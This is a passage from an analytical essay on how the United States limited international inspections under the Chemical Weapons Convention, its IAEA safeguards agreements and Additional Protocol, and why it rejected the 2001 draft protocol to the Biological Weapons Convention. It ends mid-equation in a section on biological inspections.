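No President is known to have used section 307. Nobody has ever requested a challenge inspection, so no President has had one to refuse. The section would also cover routine inspections, but no refusal of one has become public.

American officials also limited what inspectors could check in other ways. The OPCW wanted to tag chemical munitions so that it could track them until they were destroyed. The officials proposed two tags for each storage building, and the two sides settled on three. The Americans insisted on three even where a building held shells filled with two different agents, although Smithson argues that such a building needed at least six.

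Officials also refused to let inspectors weigh the army's bulk containers of chemical agent, citing safety. Privately, they admitted that some containers were not full and that weighing them would have exposed errors in the US declaration, which listed their nominal contents. The inspectors had to estimate the contents with ultrasound, which a country could fool by replacing some of the agent with water. The refusal concealed a minor embarrassment rather than a hidden arsenal, but it shows how an official can use a legitimate reason to withhold information that inspectors are entitled to have.

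Inspectors graded each host's cooperation as excellent, very good or good, and Smithson reports that the United States consistently received the lowest grade. Her evidence comes largely from anonymous interviews and ends in mid-1999, when disputes had already become less frequent. The inspections continued until the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023.

### Which countries copied the American limits

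The best evidence that another country copied section 307 is India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*, which lets the government deny an inspection it considers to be against India's national security or economic interests. Parliament passed the act less than two years after section 307 became law, and most of it came into force in July 2005.

Its refusal power has broader grounds than the American one, since section 307 does not mention economic interests. But the power applies to fewer sites, because it covers only a "Chemical Weapons Production Facility". Read literally, it would not let the government keep inspectors out of an ordinary factory or a radar station. To use it at a suspect site, the government would have to treat the site as a weapons plant, and an innocent state would want to deny that it is one. A separate section provides for challenge inspections of any facility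 or location under the convention's usual rules.

India's ban on exporting samples matches the American one more closely. *Inspection, Search, Seizure and Forfeiture*, a chapter of the Indian Act published by NACWC, India's authority for the convention, forbids inspectors to send samples to any laboratory outside India. Its wording is very similar to the American Act's. Before India passed its law, two governments had told José Bustani, then head of the OPCW, that they would copy the American sample ban. Smithson does not name them, so it is unclear whether India was one of them.

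The Indian Act does not mention American law, and the resemblance does not prove why Parliament chose these provisions. Copying is the most likely explanation for the sample ban, given its wording and timing. Copying is also plausible for the refusal power, but the two laws differ enough there that Indian legislators may have had their own concerns. There is no sign that India has used its power to obstruct the OPCW. NACWC says India completed its weapons-related inspections on schedule.

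Smithson found that other countries copied American conduct, though not American law. Russia and South Korea repeated almost word for word the American reasons for limiting tagging and sampling. India objected to weighing equipment. Smithson acknowledges that India could have got the idea elsewhere, but it sat on the Executive Council and had seen the agreement that limited weighing at American sites.

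Biden predicted that China and Iran would use section 307 as an excuse to deny inspections, but neither is known to have done so. In 1997, before Congress acted, Germany, France and Japan pushed for a rule requiring inspectors to hand over their notebooks for copying at the end of a visit. OPCW lawyers advised that the convention protected the notebooks, but the Executive Council kept the rule. Governments had their own reasons to weaken inspections, and the American example probably made it easier for them.

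### What the sample bans cost the OPCW

Inspectors carry their own analytical equipment and should rarely need a foreign laboratory, as a 1998 article in Issues in Science and Technology predicted. No inspection is known to have failed because of the American or Indian ban, so the bans have probably done little harm so far.

The difference between field and laboratory analysis could be large for an unfamiliar chemical. The field equipment compares a sample with a database of known substances, and in 1999 that database was incomplete. A negative result could mean that the sample was harmless or that the database did not yet contain the agent. A specialist laboratory can resolve this by working out the structure of an unknown compound. At the time, other governments suspected that Moscow had developed a new generation of nerve agents, which field equipment might miss.

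American officials suggested giving the OPCW a mobile laboratory developed by the Defense Department. Smithson thought this would fail, because the laboratory lacked OPCW accreditation and member states had already weakened the inspectors' field equipment. Other governments would also doubt an American analysis of an American sample, just as the United States would doubt tests that a country suspected of cheating ran on its own samples.

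The ban may not protect trade secrets well. Biden pointed out that if every American sample had to stay in the country, foreign spies would know which laboratories to target. He was more worried that a violator would use a similar ban to hide chemical weapons and later use them against American troops.

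## The national security exclusion in US agreements with the IAEA

In 1998, Congress gave the President a power to refuse inspections that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not recognise. The United States has a similar power under its agreements with the IAEA, which the IAEA accepted in writing. Those agreements exclude activities of "direct national security significance", and the United States decides which activities qualify.

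### Johnson's offer and the list of eligible facilities

The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. During the treaty negotiations in 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to this rule. They expected inspectors to disrupt their reactors and fuel plants and learn their trade secrets, while their American competitors faced neither problem. Attempts to write safeguards for the nuclear-weapon states into the treaty failed. By late 1967 the dispute had become a serious obstacle to winning over the main industrial countries, according to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a history by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation.

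President Lyndon Johnson answered the objection on 2 December 1967 by saying that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. He said that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later, and West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the importance of the offers.

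The exclusion was therefore part of the bargain from the start. The offer still served its purpose, because Germany and Japan were worried about the American nuclear industry, whose plants would be open to inspection, rather than about American warheads.

Turning the promise into a working agreement took 13 years, partly because of the cost. The United States and Britain would have as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear states together, and inspecting them all would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget. Australia proposed that the IAEA fully inspect only American and British plants that had advanced designs or were commercially sensitive. Italy, Japan and West Germany supported the idea. So states that had demanded equal treatment settled for inspections at a few plants that mattered to their own industries.

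Under the agreement, which took effect on 9 December 1980, the United States alone decides which facilities are eligible for selection and gives the IAEA a list of them. It can remove a facility that becomes associated with activities of direct national security significance, and it can move nuclear material from a listed facility to an unlisted one. The IAEA alone selects facilities from that list, though it must avoid treating similar American firms differently. It can select a facility for full safeguards, which include routine inspections, or for reporting only.

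The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants, nominates each new plant for the list. Federal agencies then check the plant for national security significance, and the State Department sends the updated list to Congress before giving it to the IAEA, according to the NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*.

### What Articles 1.b, 1.c and 7 protect

The 1980 agreement covers nuclear material at listed facilities. The Additional Protocol, which the United States signed on 12 June 1998, also requires declarations about nuclear research, uranium mines, exports and the manufacture of specialised equipment. Inspectors can request complementary access to check these declarations.

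The IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model text in 1997. The United States accepted every article and added two provisions, Articles 1.b and 1.c. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) sets out both provisions and the managed access rules in Article 7.

| Article | What it protects | What the United States may do | Do non-nuclear states have it? |
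|---|---|---|---|
| 1.b | Activities of direct national security significance, and locations or information associated with them | Leave them out of its declarations and refuse access | No |
| 1.c | The same | Admit inspectors under restrictions | No |
| 7 | Information that could help others make nuclear weapons, commercial secrets, safety and physical security | Admit inspectors under restrictions that still let them check for undeclared activity | Yes |

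Article 7 allows fewer grounds for restricting inspectors than some governments wanted. In the committee that drafted the model text, Australia suggested national security as a ground and Germany suggested protecting any classified information, but the committee included neither. The Netherlands objected that the German proposal would let a state classify whatever it liked. The United States wanted a short list of grounds so that states could not put everything under managed access (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*).

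It also included a proviso that restrictions under Article 7 must not stop the IAEA from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that a location contains no undeclared material or activities. Committee members understood that the IAEA would decide what was needed.

Article 1.c has no such proviso, and it lets the United States use managed access on national security grounds, which American negotiators had helped to keep out of other countries' protocols. Linton Brooks, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of American warheads, told the Senate committee that managed access under Article 1 was "more robust" than under Article 7. It suits sites that do both civil and secret work. The Pentagon expected to use it only at sites that the Energy Department had declared and that also held something of military value, and to rely on the exclusion everywhere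 else.

A separate arrangement with the IAEA gives examples of managed access under Article 1.c. They largely repeat the chemical weapons list, including measures such as covering equipment and logging off computers, but omit random selective access, which lets inspectors choose the buildings they enter. The United States probably had little need for that measure because it could leave a sensitive building out of its declaration.

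### Why the IAEA cannot contest an exclusion

Article 1.b permits exclusions "only" where applying the protocol would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, or to associated locations or information. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) quotes the full wording, which does not specify who decides whether this condition is met. In principle, the IAEA might have argued that a particular laboratory had no direct national security significance.

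American officials ruled out that argument before ratification. On 30 April 2002 Kenneth Brill, the US ambassador to the IAEA, wrote to its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of Articles 1.b and 1.c. He added that no one else could interpret US decisions and that the United States would not have to justify them. ElBaradei did not reply. Senate staff who raised the letter with IAEA officials in Washington and Vienna found no sign of a negative reaction.

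The IAEA would have struggled to contest an exclusion, because it could not show that a building had no national security significance without knowing what went on inside.

Brooks told the senators in January 2004 that the IAEA had no right even to question an exclusion. Mark Esper, a Pentagon official, said that the United States could deny access "anytime, anyplace". Twenty years earlier, the United States had used almost the same phrase to describe the chemical weapons inspections it wanted all countries to accept. Brooks promised restraint, saying that the clause was not "a national inconvenience exemption" for agencies that disliked filling in forms. But the department whose secrets are at stake alone decides whether to use the exclusion, so restraint depends largely on that department.

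Most exclusions will never lead to a refusal that anyone notices, because the United States leaves the excluded activities out of its declaration. Brill told the IAEA that the United States would declare only unclassified activities that it could open far enough for inspectors to verify, with managed access if necessary. The IAEA therefore works from a list that American agencies have already cleared.

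In other states, the IAEA can ask for access when a declaration looks incomplete. Brill's letter also restricted such requests in the United States. The United States expects the IAEA to judge completeness only by what the declaration covers about civil activities, so leaving out a secret laboratory does not count as an inconsistency. When the United States excludes a location, it also no longer has to offer other proof.

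Brill also refused environmental sampling at any current or former nuclear weapons production site. Inspectors take such samples, often by wiping surfaces, to find tiny traces of nuclear material. Burk (2004), testifying as an acting assistant secretary of state in *U.S.-IAEA Additional Protocol*, recalled that sampling revealed omissions in North Korea's account of its plutonium in 1992. Sampling later detected enriched uranium in Iran, which had denied enriching any.

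Burk argued that letting inspectors learn how a warhead works could violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is a better reason for excluding weapons sites than convenience. The treaty forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors come from many countries. This argument justifies keeping inspectors away from weapon designs, but it doesn't explain why the exclusion also covers military and intelligence work unrelated to nuclear weapons.

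### What Congress added

The Senate committee approved the protocol by 19 votes to 0 on 4 March 2004. The full Senate approved it on 31 March, and the vote was unanimous according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Passes Additional Protocol*. By contrast, the Senate had been divided over the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The exclusion seems to explain much of the difference. The leaders of the Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon and the nuclear weapons laboratories, wrote that the exclusion and managed access met their committee's security concerns. But the protocol also required less of the United States than the chemical treaty did. Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, relayed the administration's assurance that an inspection in the United States was very unlikely.

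Two conditions bound the President, and both were about preparing American sites. The Congressional Record's *Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency Regarding Safeguards* (2004) gives their text. Before ratifying, the President had to certify that certain work would be complete within 180 days of ratification:

- Under the first condition, regulations on the exclusion would be in force, managed access would follow guidance agreed between agencies, and declared locations of direct national security significance would have finished their security and counter-intelligence training.
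- Under the second, agencies would have completed the necessary vulnerability assessments, which examine what inspectors could learn at a site.

The 180 days matched the time the United States had to submit its first declaration. The second condition addressed a gap in the existing vulnerability assessments. The Pentagon and the Energy Department had carried out ten in 1999 and 2000, but the administration admitted that the assumptions behind them no longer held.

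The Senate also attached eight understandings. The most important made Brill's letter the standard for carrying out the protocol. Another required the President to tell Congress before adding a location to the declaration, and gave Congress 60 days to block the addition. If the President removed a location for security reasons, he had to tell Congress why. Two more protected nuclear weapons data and confidential business information. Another two required annual reports on American efforts to get other states to sign and on American help to the IAEA. The last two confirmed that the managed access list was only illustrative, called for notice of further arrangements with the IAEA, and made amendments subject to the US Constitution.

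The United States did not have to send these conditions and understandings to the IAEA, because they governed relations between the Senate and the President. They also did not widen the exclusion. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, this agreement already let the United States refuse inspections, so senators focused on making sure agencies would be ready to use that power.

Congress passed the implementing act in December 2006. The U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits* requires government personnel to accompany IAEA inspectors at all times. The President must repeat the vulnerability assessments at least every five years. Congress must receive the list of locations, with reasons for declaring each one, at least 60 days before the IAEA does. The same notice applies to later additions and removals. Nationals of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism may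 not take part in inspections.

These reporting rules require more explanation than section 307 of the chemical weapons act does, but only to Congress. They apply only to locations that the President declares or removes from the list, so they do not require him to give reasons for locations he never declares.

The protocol took effect on 6 January 2009, when the American ambassador formally notified ElBaradei, according to NEI Magazine's *US Additional Protocol enters into force* (2009). More than ten years had passed since the signing. Uribe and colleagues suggest that the time needed to prepare facilities for inspectors may explain the delay.

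In May 2009 President Obama sent Congress the draft declaration, which agencies had already checked for anything of direct national security significance. He considered it sensitive but not classified. The Government Printing Office accidentally published it, then took it off its website after a public controversy. Congress's auditors later reported that the release did not appear to have damaged national security, according to *List of U.S. nuclear facilities declared to the IAEA under Additional Protocol* (2017) by the IPFM, an international panel of experts on fissile materials. This suggests that the declaration contained little that an adversary could use.

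### How often inspectors have come

The list of eligible facilities had more than 200 entries in 1980, over 250 in 2004 and about 300 in 2017. The IAEA has inspected very few of them, though in a state without nuclear weapons it would have had to inspect them all. Burk told the Senate that the agency had inspected 17 by January 2004, and never more than five in one year.

White-Horton and Lane, in *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, give figures from a database that Oak Ridge National Laboratory maintains for the government.

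| Period | Where inspectors went | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 to 1990 | Six nuclear power stations, six fuel plants, one storage site and one centrifuge enrichment plant | 209 |
| 1994 to about 2017 | Five sites holding surplus material from the weapons programme | More than 600 |
| 2014 and 2015 | Urenco USA, an enrichment plant in New Mexico | One each year |

In the 1980s inspectors went mostly to commercial plants, as Johnson had intended when he made his offer. The IAEA began in 1981 with two power reactors and one fuel plant, and replaced them with others about every two years. By the end of 1984 it had selected every American commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors, either for full safeguards or for reporting. From August 1983 to July 1985 its inspectors could also make unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls of a new government enrichment plant at Portsmouth,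 Ohio. Centrifuges are among the most sensitive nuclear technologies because they can produce material for reactors or for bombs.

The IAEA stopped inspecting in the United States in 1993 to save money. In 1994 Washington asked it to check several tons of plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the weapons programme no longer needed, and the IAEA resumed inspections on condition that the United States paid for them. The sites included Hanford, Rocky Flats and the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, all of which had helped to make nuclear weapons. Inspectors entered particular storage vaults but saw none of the secret work around them. By 2017 they regularly inspected only one site, a plutonium store at Savannah River in South Carolina, which they visited about once a month.

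These visits show that inspectors can enter a weapons site without learning its secrets, at least when the host chooses which vault to open. They are weaker evidence of American restraint, because the 1980 agreement lets the United States withdraw material from inspected facilities. Inspectors can confirm that surplus plutonium is in the vault, but the agreement doesn't prevent the United States from returning it to military use.

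Accounts of the years after 2010 appear to conflict. On a page last updated in December 2020, the NRC reported that the IAEA had inspected 12 NRC-licensed facilities since 1980 but had selected none for inspection since 2010. White-Horton and Lane record inspections in 2014 and 2015 at Urenco USA, an NRC-licensed facility.

Both accounts are probably correct. Urenco was one of four plants that the IAEA had selected only for reporting. Article 11 of the *Protocol to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, the 1977 text that governs such plants, allows inspectors to visit them to verify design information. The NRC might not count such a visit as an inspection. The six power stations and six fuel plants of the 1980s also add up to the NRC's total of 12 without Urenco. White-Horton and Lane use both "visit" and "inspection" for what happened at Urenco, but neither account confirms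 that the visits took place under Article 11.

Neither account gives the number of complementary access visits since 2009. Burk had expected such visits to be infrequent in other countries and even rarer in the United States. The NRC's *Additional Protocol* explains how a licensed plant would prepare for one, with federal officials present to protect classified and commercial information, but does not record how many have taken place.

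The IAEA inspected few US plants because it could not afford to visit more, not because of the exclusion. Even after the United States had removed everything it considered sensitive, far more plants were eligible than inspectors could visit. Senator Joseph Biden told the Senate in 2004 that the earlier offer was "more symbolic than real", and that until 1994 the IAEA had applied safeguards to only two power reactors and two fuel plants. That is roughly how many were under safeguards at a typical time in the 1980s, but inspectors went to 14 facilities over the decade. His criticism fits the later period better, when inspectors were mostly checking surplus bomb material and commercial plants had to do little beyond sending in reports.

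### Whether American acceptance persuaded other states

American officials defended the protocol mainly as a way to persuade other states to accept their own. Brooks believed that fewer states would have done so if the United States had not accepted one too. He and Burk were asking senators to vote for the protocol, so their claim needs independent support.

In the negotiations of 1996 and 1997, Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain, which all had large civil nuclear industries, resisted American attempts to strengthen the draft Additional Protocol and pointed out that it would not apply to the United States. Hirsch (2004), in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*, credits President Clinton with breaking the deadlock by promising to apply the new measures as fully as possible in the United States. Japan and Germany then insisted that the nuclear-weapon states act with "a certain degree of parallelism".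 At the meeting on 15 May 1997 where the IAEA's board approved the model text, all five nuclear-weapon states said which measures they would accept. Rosenthal and colleagues, whose history the US Energy Department funded, conclude that the board could not have reached consensus without those commitments.

In his letter to the meeting, Clinton committed the United States to the whole protocol except where it involved information or locations of direct national security significance. The governments that had complained about unequal treatment still approved the model text, which is good evidence that they found this exclusion tolerable.

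Belgium, Germany and Spain, along with ten other members of the European Union, brought their protocols into force on 30 April 2004 without waiting for the United States to ratify its own. The US protocol took effect nearly five years later.

Adoption grew over the same years. In late March 2004, just before the Senate voted, 81 states had signed protocols and 39 had brought them into force. By mid-2009, a few months after the US protocol took effect, 86 non-nuclear states had adopted the full model text, according to Uribe and colleagues. By 2018, the NRC counted 133 states with protocols in force, out of 181 with safeguards agreements, and another 15 that had signed protocols but not yet brought them into force.

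So Clinton's promise probably helped to produce a strong model text and the early signatures, but American ratification probably explains little of the later growth. The IAEA also ran regional seminars to encourage states to join, and in February 2004 President Bush proposed that only states with a signed protocol should be able to import equipment for civil nuclear programmes. Biden told the Senate that American willingness to accept the protocol had been crucial to the 1995 decision to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, but this is doubtful because the committee that negotiated the protocol did not begin work until 1996.

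Some states objected to the unequal terms and did not join. In 1996 Egypt wanted the model text to commit the IAEA to applying safeguards in "a universal and non-discriminatory manner", and Brazil objected to letting nuclear-weapon states choose which measures to accept. The five nuclear-weapon states responded in January 1997 with wording that let each of them choose, and the United States warned that any attempt to get more would fail.

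Dropping the American exclusion would probably not have satisfied these critics. Egypt also wanted protocols for states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Israel, India and Pakistan. Many non-nuclear states object more broadly to the slow pace of disarmament. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that a group including Brazil and Egypt complained at the treaty's May 2026 review conference that the nuclear-weapon states had shown too little flexibility.

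The other nuclear-weapon states accepted less than the United States did. Britain and France left out parts of the model text and applied the rest only to activities linked to non-nuclear states. NTI, a non-governmental organisation that works on nuclear security, notes that neither country's protocol has a national security exemption. Russia and China left out complementary access entirely. Russia's protocol also has an exclusion, broader than the American one because it covers threats to the "national interest" as well as to security. Other countries continued to adopt protocols despite these gaps, which suggests that non-nuclear governments did not much mind how the five nuclear powers limited inspections in their own countries.

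### Why the exclusion did little harm

An inspector who found an undeclared warhead plant in the United States would not have found a violation, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits the United States to have nuclear weapons. In the letter, Brill told the IAEA that the United States had undeclared nuclear activities and would continue to have them. The Senate committee remarked that there was little for the IAEA to discover.

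In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the bargain needed no minimum level of monitoring to deter American cheating, because the activities the United States withheld from inspection were allowed. The United States could make the exclusion as broad as it liked without reducing the chance of catching a violation.

IAEA inspections in the United States had other purposes, and the exclusion did not prevent them from serving most of these. The inspections gave the IAEA a place to develop methods for use in states without nuclear weapons. They also showed Germany and Japan that American companies would bear some of the same burden. The terms were fairly equal, because Article 7 gives American companies no more protection for their commercial secrets than foreign companies receive. If the burden on American industry was too light, it was mainly because the IAEA selected so few commercial plants.

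The exclusion could still hide one kind of treaty violation. The United States could secretly help another country build nuclear weapons and withhold the evidence on national security grounds. The IAEA might learn of such help from the receiving country, which would have to declare its own nuclear activities and imports. That check would fail if both governments lied or if the receiving country had no protocol.

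The same clause would be far more damaging in a non-nuclear state's protocol. The IAEA has to establish that such a state has no hidden weapons programme, and with the clause the state could put one in an excluded building and refuse to discuss it. Non-nuclear states must therefore accept the whole model text, without an Article 1.b.

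## The 2001 US rejection of inspections for biological weapons

The United States accepted chemical and nuclear inspections once it had enough protection for its secrets. In July 2001 it rejected inspections for biological weapons, although the draft agreement gave inspected states more protection than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. American officials argued that the draft would put secrets at risk and still not catch violators.

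The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme while it was a member. After an anthrax outbreak near one of its weapons facilities at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin did not admit to offensive work there until 1992.

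In 1991 the United States blocked talks on verification because it thought international inspectors could not verify the ban on biological weapons. Ward, who had been deputy head of the American delegation, writes in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that the Clinton administration shared that doubt but believed more openness could still deter cheating. Negotiations on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention began in Geneva in 1995. Their mandate asked for measures that were reliable but "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby 2025). On 30 March 2001 the chairman, Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, issued a 210-page compromise draft.

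### What the draft protocol would have required

Each member would have declared its biodefence programme every year, along with its highest-security laboratories, some vaccine plants and some sites that worked with listed pathogens. Smaller biodefence facilities would have been exempt. Surveys that governments submitted during the talks suggested that Canada would declare 30 to 50 facilities and Italy about 40.

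A new organisation with a staff of about 250 could have made up to 120 visits a year worldwide. Between half and three-quarters would have gone to declared facilities chosen at random, with 14 days' notice and no more than four visitors. Only the host would have been allowed to operate the cameras. No country would have received more than seven random visits a year, and plants making ordinary drugs and antibiotics would have been exempt at first (Brugger, *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*). The visited state would have decided how much the visitors saw inside (Pearson, Dando and Sims, *The Composite Protocol Text*, 2001).

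A member could also have asked for an investigation of a suspicious disease outbreak, an alleged attack or a particular facility. Facility investigations resembled challenge inspections for chemical weapons and had the same 84-hour limit, but their rules favoured the inspected state more.

| | Chemical challenge inspection | Biological facility investigation (2001 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Council vote | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it | Goes ahead only if a simple majority approves |
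| Access inside the site | Negotiated between the team and the inspected state | Negotiated, but the inspected state makes the final decision |
| Samples | The inspected state may limit what the analysis looks for | The inspected state may refuse sampling |
| Duty to offer other proof | Yes | Yes |

The inspected state could also use managed access, for example by covering equipment, and could close especially sensitive parts of a building if they were unrelated to the investigation. The draft barred it from using these rights to hide a violation.

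### The American objections

Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation, announced on 25 July 2001 that the United States would not support the draft protocol even with changes. The U.S. State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons.

Mahley's first complaint was that the protocol would not catch violators. Almost any biological facility of some size could do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands. The draft would have covered a small selection of such facilities, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of those, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. Mahley added that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

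The second complaint was that inspections could expose commercial and biodefence secrets. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of a company's market, and the arrangement of its equipment can reveal why it produces more cheaply than its rivals. Even if a company covered much of the plant, it might not know what a visitor had worked out. By participants' own descriptions, the United States also had the most extensive biodefence programme of any country in the talks. Mahley said that declaring the whole programme would expose sensitive work, while exempting part of it would let a violator use the same exemptions.

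Mahley also argued that the protections could do harm. If an innocent company covered its equipment, a hostile government or a competitor might accuse it of hiding weapons, and the company could clear its name only by revealing the secret it was protecting. This is a serious objection to managed access in general. But Mahley was less worried about the protections that Washington wanted in order to win Senate approval. He conceded that other countries could in theory abuse those, but said any objective observer would recognise the abuse. He did not explain why observers would judge one kind of restriction so much more accurately than the other.

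### Whether the two complaints fit together

Inspections can expose trade secrets and still fail to detect cheating. A competitor may be able to estimate from the size of a fermenter how much vaccine a company expects to sell, while an inspector who sees the same fermenter may not learn whether anyone grew anthrax in it last month. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the least monitoring that would deter cheating may be more than a state is willing to allow. Mahley claimed that no amount of access would be enough. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the rejection to concern about proprietary information and omits the American argument that inspections would not detect cheating.

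The first complaint depends on what the protocol was for. In September 2000 Mahley had told Congress that the United States never expected the protocol to make the convention effectively verifiable, and that the aim was to complicate cheating by opening up sites that a violator could misuse. Rosenberg, who supported the protocol and chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, quotes this testimony in *Allergic Reaction* and accuses officials of judging the draft by a standard that nobody had meant it to meet.

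She also cites Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, who thought a government would ideally hide a weapons programme inside a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. If it had to declare the plant and might receive visitors there, it would probably move the work to a secret site, at greater cost and risk.

The chance of a visit was small, however. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) assumes 2,500 declared facilities worldwide. With 90 random visits a year, an average facility would have a 3.6 per cent chance of a visit each year and about a 17 per cent chance of at least one in five years. The chance would be higher in a country with only a few facilities, because every country that declared any would receive at least two visits in five years. Even so, a violator with two weeks' notice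 and control of the cameras might have accepted the risk of a visit.

The second complaint also conflicts with the 2000 testimony. Mahley had said that the United States had not lost sensitive military or commercial information through chemical inspections, and that he was confident biological sites would be equally well protected by the time a protocol was ready. The draft protocol that followed was less intrusive than the chemical treaty. Mahley may have changed his mind about how much visitors could infer, but he did not explain in the July statement what had changed.

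### How far Washington had weakened the draft itself

American negotiators had asked for many of the limits that weakened the visits. Rosenberg reports that they insisted on exempting some biodefence facilities, opposed declaring production plants other than vaccine plants, and secured the ban on sampling during visits. They also replaced stricter managed access rules with host control over access. The purpose of random visits changed from confirming that declarations were accurate to increasing confidence that they were consistent. Mahley acknowledged in July that the biodefence provisions included several elements the United States had demanded.

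Pearson and his co-authors, who also supported the protocol, therefore called it illogical for Washington to complain that the declarations were incomplete. Their case is good when applied to declared sites. A version with sampling, wider declarations and firmer access rules would have given a violator more to fear from a visit.

But it would not have solved the problem of small secret laboratories. Ward notes that a few kilograms of an agent could sicken or kill many thousands of people, and that the equipment to make it might fit in one room. A government would not need a stockpile, because it could take over a legitimate plant and grow the agent within days. Inspectors could find such a room only if intelligence led them to it. Much of the weakness of the visits came from American demands, and most of the rest came from the nature of the weapon.

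### Trial visits, drug makers and allies

Other countries had tested the visits. Rosenberg counts 12 reported trials, half of which involved more than one country or included foreign observers. According to Rosenberg, the conclusion in every case was that visits would increase confidence and that hosts could protect confidential information. The trial sites included a British pharmaceutical research site, an Iranian vaccine plant, and biodefence facilities in Spain and Australia. The United States submitted no official report of a trial of its own.

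Like the British trials of chemical inspections, these trials were a better test of protecting secrets than of detecting cheating. Two biodefence trials are also limited evidence about a programme as large as the American one. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, a September 2001 editorial from the Harvard Sussex Program, proposed more joint trials at industrial and biodefence sites, including investigations as well as visits. Those trials would have been a good test of Mahley's claim about inference.

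The drug makers' position is harder to establish. Rosenberg, whose account is second-hand, says that American biotechnology companies worried most about their proprietary microbial strains, and that the draft met the essential concerns they had expressed. Their trade associations took no public position on the draft, but that does not show that companies were content with it. Rosenberg also accuses American officials of encouraging industry's objections in order to conceal the government's own, and notes that European firms, often parts of the same multinationals, had worked with governments that supported the protocol.

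Supporters also pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration carried out some 22,000 inspections a year, so seven foreign visits would add little to the burden. This was a stronger reply to concerns about disruption than to concerns about secrecy, because American regulators do not work for a rival country. However, foreign regulators already inspected some American plants that exported medicines.

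American allies wanted to finish the agreement. More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had said that week that Tóth's draft should be the basis for a final decision. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, claimed that the Clinton administration would probably have rejected it too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Clinton's White House, replied that the administration would have "embraced" the protocol, Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the original convention, told Congress that the protocol was clearly imperfect but would improve American security.

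Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted definitions that Ward believed would protect its weapons work, and Iran would not accept any protocol unless the dispute over export controls was settled. Pakistan demanded the right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds, much as Congress in 1998 had allowed the President to do for chemical inspections. In May 2001 China, Iran and Pakistan were among the countries that asked to return to the earlier draft with its unresolved disputes. Since every participant had a veto, Ward may well be right. But the United States refused before it was clear whether these countries would give way, and so took most of the blame. Rissanen (2001), in *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision*, found that the harshest early criticism came from Cuba and Iran.

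### The secret biodefence projects

Six weeks after the rejection, the New York Times revealed three secret American projects. The Pentagon had built a small production plant in Nevada from commercial parts, partly to learn whether such a plant could be detected. The plant had made only harmless substitutes for biological agents. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomb, without a fuse. The Pentagon also planned to make a modified strain of anthrax to test its vaccine.

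The government said the projects were defensive and therefore legal. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called that a gross misreading of the convention. Brugger (2001) reports in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that a Pentagon spokeswoman denied that secrecy about the projects had influenced the rejection, but said in the same briefing that the protocol would have made biodefence very hard. Her denial does not rule out a broader worry about exposing such work.

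The Harvard Sussex editorial argued that secrecy was itself a risk, because other states are usually reassured when a government routinely declares the location and general nature of its biodefence work, but may be alarmed to learn the same facts from a leak. A European official told Brugger that Washington would have been the first to accuse another country that did such work.

### Why restrictions cost more at biological sites

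The Biological Weapons Convention allows work with dangerous agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, so the same facility or culture can be legal or illegal depending on what it is for. Traces of sarin at a fertiliser factory are nearly conclusive evidence of a chemical weapons violation, and covering the factory's computers during the inspection does little to weaken that evidence. Anthrax in a biodefence laboratory is much weaker evidence of a violation, because the laboratory may hold it for permitted research.

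Inspectors therefore have to combine weaker clues, such as whether a plant has more capacity than its sales require. Rosenberg notes that UN inspectors in Iraq became good at spotting mismatches of this kind. If the clues are independent, the odds of a violation after an inspection are

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times r_1\times r_2\times\cdots\times r_n,$$

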